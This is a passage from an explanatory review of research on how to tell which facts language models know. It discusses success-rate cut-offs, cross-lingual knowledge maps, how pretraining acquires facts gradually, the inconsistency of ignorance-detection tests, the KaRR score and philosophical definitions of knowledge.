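Collecting more answers reduces the number of facts affected, but it doesn't help with a fact right at the cut-off. With 100 answers, a fact with a true rate of 0.5 would still pass a majority test 46 percent of the time. How much this matters depends on how many facts have success rates close to a cut-off.

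### How many facts fall in between?

Aijaz and colleagues measured success rates for 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. A separate language model wrote two questions for each fact, one in Arabic and one in English. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered each question eight times. A program checked each response for any accepted form of the correct answer and counted hedged responses as wrong.

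Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 percent of the facts were unknown. For 91 to 98 percent of those, none of the eight answers was correct. The table shows the percentages for two of the models. The "weak" figures are what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Model and language | Known | Weak | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Arabic | 12.9 | 4.0 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, English | 17.0 | 3.0 | 80.0 |
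| gpt-oss-120B, Arabic | 14.6 | 10.2 | 75.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, English | 23.2 | 9.6 | 67.2 |

If every number of correct answers from zero to eight were equally common, 44 percent of the facts would be weak. The actual share is much smaller, so most facts on this test are near one extreme or the other.

The known and unknown labels are also stable. The researchers asked Gemma 4 12B about 5,004 facts again and collected eight new answers for each. Of the 1,814 unknown facts, 98.9 percent kept their label and only one became known. Among the known facts, 93.3 percent kept their label, compared with 59.6 percent of the weak facts.

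However, several features of the test make the middle group smaller. The facts are obscure, so many of them score zero. On Gekhman and colleagues' more varied questions, 40 percent of facts fell between HighlyKnown and Unknown, though those middle categories are also broader. Aijaz and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the chance of getting the most likely answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 80 percent and its only rival has 20 percent, the model will produce it about 88 percent of the time at that temperature.

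The stability test repeated the same questions, so it measures random variation, not the effect of wording. Comparing the English and Arabic results gives some idea of that effect. gpt-oss-120B knew 23.2 percent of the facts in English but only 14.6 percent in Arabic, so more than a third of the facts it knew in English were not known in Arabic. Some of that gap may come from grading. A grading model's grades differed from the program's on about 13 percent of gpt-oss-120B's results, mostly because the program had rejected correct answers.

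The evidence from Aijaz and colleagues does not settle whether the unknown facts are missing from the models or just hard to recall. They conclude that the facts are missing, since the models almost never produced the right answers and a probe could distinguish known facts from unknown ones before the model answered, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95. But the eight answers all came from one wording, and the probe may partly detect how familiar a name is, as it could in the experiments of Ashuach and colleagues. Letting Gemma 4 12B reason first also raised its share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5 to 9.0 percent, so some facts that it had failed to produce were probably stored.

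Different models tended to lack the same facts. For models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75 to 91 percent of those unknown to either. For known facts, the overlap was only 16 to 61 percent. Much of this contrast is expected by chance. If two models each lacked a random 90 percent of the facts, the overlap would be 82 percent for unknown facts and 5 percent for known ones. The actual overlap was 5 to 12 times the level expected by chance for known facts, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones, which fits poorly with the paper's title. The agreement on both kinds of fact suggests that the labels are not arbitrary and partly reflect what the models' training data had in common.

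### Do models learn facts suddenly or gradually?

A sharp line would be easier to defend if models learned each fact in a single step. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this by resuming the training of OLMo, an open model, and adding passages about invented people, places and events. In the main experiments, they showed the model each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, and tracked the probability it gave to the correct answers on 1,800 cloze prompts.

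On average, the probability rose soon after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. Forgetting slowed over time, with the model losing about the same share of its gain each time the number of training steps since the last exposure doubled. Repeated exposures added up, so the probability climbed in small increments.

Small steps in probability can still cause a sudden change in the model's answer. Suppose that "Rome" stays at 20 percent as Dante's birthplace, while "Florence" starts at 2 percent and each exposure multiplies its probability by 1.5, even after some forgetting:

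| Exposures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Florence" | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| Greedy answer | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Florence |

The sixth exposure changes the model's answer, but it has the same effect on the probability as each of the other five. A test based on greedy answers would make it look as if the model had learned the fact suddenly.

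Gradual learning could also divide facts into two groups. Chang and colleagues suggest that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures so long that the model forgets everything it gained before it sees the fact again. With enough training, a fact that appears more often than this would become the model's answer, but a rarer fact never would. They inferred this threshold by extending the forgetting curves and did not observe it directly.

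Their results also suggest that repeating identical text is one source of sensitivity to wording. When they repeated a passage verbatim, the model initially improved more on its exact sentences than on paraphrases of them, but this gap almost disappeared when they reworded the passage each time.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each birthplace, employer and so on was. Their performance then stopped improving for a while, at the level achievable from these frequencies alone. Finally, they began to learn facts about individuals, and their accuracy rose steadily.

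During the pause, the models were learning to use a person's name to look up information. To confirm this, the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model already past this stage, and the pause disappeared. So the models gained the ability to recall such facts fairly abruptly but accumulated the facts themselves over time.

A smooth average doesn't show that each fact was learned gradually, though. Average accuracy would also rise gradually if a model learned every fact in one step but at different times. Zucchet and colleagues report averages, so their curves fit both possibilities. They also found that the models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn about the people in the training data, so confidence is a poor guide to which facts a model has learned.

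A model's activations don't cleanly separate known from unknown facts either, even when a researcher controls the training. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on some invented biographies and left out others. A classifier then used the model's activations to predict whether a question concerned people from the training set, people outside it, or both. It was right 67 to 69 percent of the time overall, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing, but only about half the time on the mixed questions. Exposure is also only a proxy for what the model has stored, because a model can be trained on a fact without retaining it.

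### Tests for ignorance disagree

Developers often want to detect when a model doesn't know a fact without having the correct answer themselves, for instance so that the model can decline to answer. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) compared six tests for this in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* They made small changes to multiple-choice questions, adding extra spaces, typos or one simple worked example, or shuffling the answer options. These changes should not affect what a model knows.

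The table shows how consistent each test was on Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the number of questions the test flagged as gaps in the model's knowledge both before and after the change, as a percentage of those it flagged at least once.

| Test | Spaces | Typos | Shuffled options | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 49 | 46 | 44 | 68 |
| Model states its confidence | 42 | 42 | 20 | 27 |
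| Classifier on activations | 40 | 46 | 55 | 32 |
| Model can choose "none of the above" | 23 | 23 | 25 | 12 |
| Model is asked if it needs more information | 77 | 68 | 67 | 5 |
| Model checks its own answer | 66 | 62 | 52 | 49 |

Some of these figures overstate the inconsistency because a test flagged few questions. In the case with 5 percent overlap, the test gave the same result before and after the change on 93 percent of all questions. Shuffling the options also often changed the model's answer. On the questions that a test accepted both times, Llama chose the same answer only 70 to 82 percent of the time. When the answer changes, a different test result may be reasonable because the test is evaluating a different answer.

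Different methods also gave conflicting results. In the worst case, with Mistral 7B on common-sense questions, two methods agreed on 7 percent of the questions. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so random noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The two methods flagged very different numbers of questions, and one must have flagged most of those that the other accepted. Adjusting the cut-offs might reduce the disagreement, but Zhao and colleagues had already tuned them on separate questions for the methods that use them.

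The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer map by Aijaz and colleagues shows a similar problem. Qwen3.6 35B hedged on 70 percent of the facts it didn't know in Arabic and on 21 percent of those it didn't know in English. A developer who used hedging as a sign of ignorance would detect a much larger share of the unknown facts in Arabic than in English.

### Stored or not, by degrees, or relative to a question?

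One view is that a model's parameters either contain a fact or don't, and that answers vary because recall is unreliable. The small middle group and the stable unknown labels fit this view well. So does a result from Gekhman and colleagues, who trained PaLM 2 further on various sets of facts and tested it on others. It never answered more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown facts correctly.

But facts that vary smoothly in strength could produce the same pattern. Suppose we measure strength by the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and facts are spread evenly between −6 and 6. Only 18 percent of the facts would have log-odds between −1.1 and 1.1, the range that gives a success rate between 25 and 75 percent. The other 82 percent would have success rates below 25 or above 75 percent, even though nothing separates the facts into two kinds.

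Researchers could test these views by teaching a model many invented facts, each an intermediate number of times, and measuring the success rate for each fact separately. If storage is all or nothing, the facts should split into a group with high success rates and a group near zero. If storage comes in degrees, most success rates should fall somewhere in between.

SliCK's categories give some support to the second view. After further training on a representative mix of facts, PaLM 2 correctly answered 98.0 percent of HighlyKnown facts, 67.6 percent of MaybeKnown, 14.1 percent of WeaklyKnown and 1.8 percent of Unknown, so the categories capture differences that a yes-or-no label would lose. But unreliable recall could produce the same ordering if some stored facts are harder to recall than others.

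Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, built the idea of degrees into their score, KaRR. It measures how much more probable an object becomes when the prompt specifies both the subject and the relation, averaged over many wordings and names:

KaRR = √( P(object | subject, relation) / P(object | subject) × P(object | subject, relation) / P(object | relation) )

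The first ratio compares the full question with prompts about the same subject and other relations. The second compares it with prompts about the same relation and other subjects, which corrects for common answers. Dong and colleagues still need a cut-off to report the share of facts a model knows. They chose 22 because it gave about the same share for GPT-2 XL as human judges did on a sample of 200.

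Three invented examples show how this differs from a threshold on probability:

| Fact | P with subject and relation | P with subject only | P with relation only | KaRR | Known at 22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante, place of birth, Florence | 30% | 2% | 0.5% | 30 | yes |
| A fact with a very rare object | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 71 | yes |
| Jean Marais, native language, French | 95% | 5% | 30% | 7.8 | no |

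A probability threshold of 0.5 would reverse all three classifications. KaRR is better at detecting that a model has learned something about a rare object, but the threshold better predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In a control test, KaRR counted only 1.9 percent of deliberately false facts with common objects as known. But its scores for individual facts agreed only moderately with human judgments (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect).

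A third view is that "known" has no meaning apart from a way of asking. Fierro and colleagues show how much depends on the definition of knowledge, though they don't argue for this view. They adapted five philosophical definitions to language models. In their example, Llama 3 8B's answers were that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs.

| Definition | What it requires of a model | Does it know that platypuses are mammals? |
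|---|---|---|
| True belief | confidence in the fact and everything that follows from it, with no contradictions | no |
| Justified true belief | confidence in the fact and a sound justification for it | yes |
| Predictive accuracy | beliefs that usually lead to correct and relevant predictions | yes |
| Intellectual virtue | a correct belief that results from aiming at the truth | not tested |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | the fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | not tested |

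The definition of knowledge based on intellectual virtue was the most popular in a survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. It would exclude a lucky guess, even one that stayed correct under every wording, but researchers have no established way to test whether a model meets it. The respondents also disagreed about whether language models currently know anything. Among philosophers, 54 percent said no and 11 percent said yes, while computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes.

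These disagreements are more about the meaning of "know" than about what a model's parameters contain. The third view goes too far if it treats each wording of a fact as a separate fact. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models with sentence forms that the training data had never used for the person in question, and the models still answered correctly. What the models had learned about each person was therefore not tied to the sentences they were trained on.
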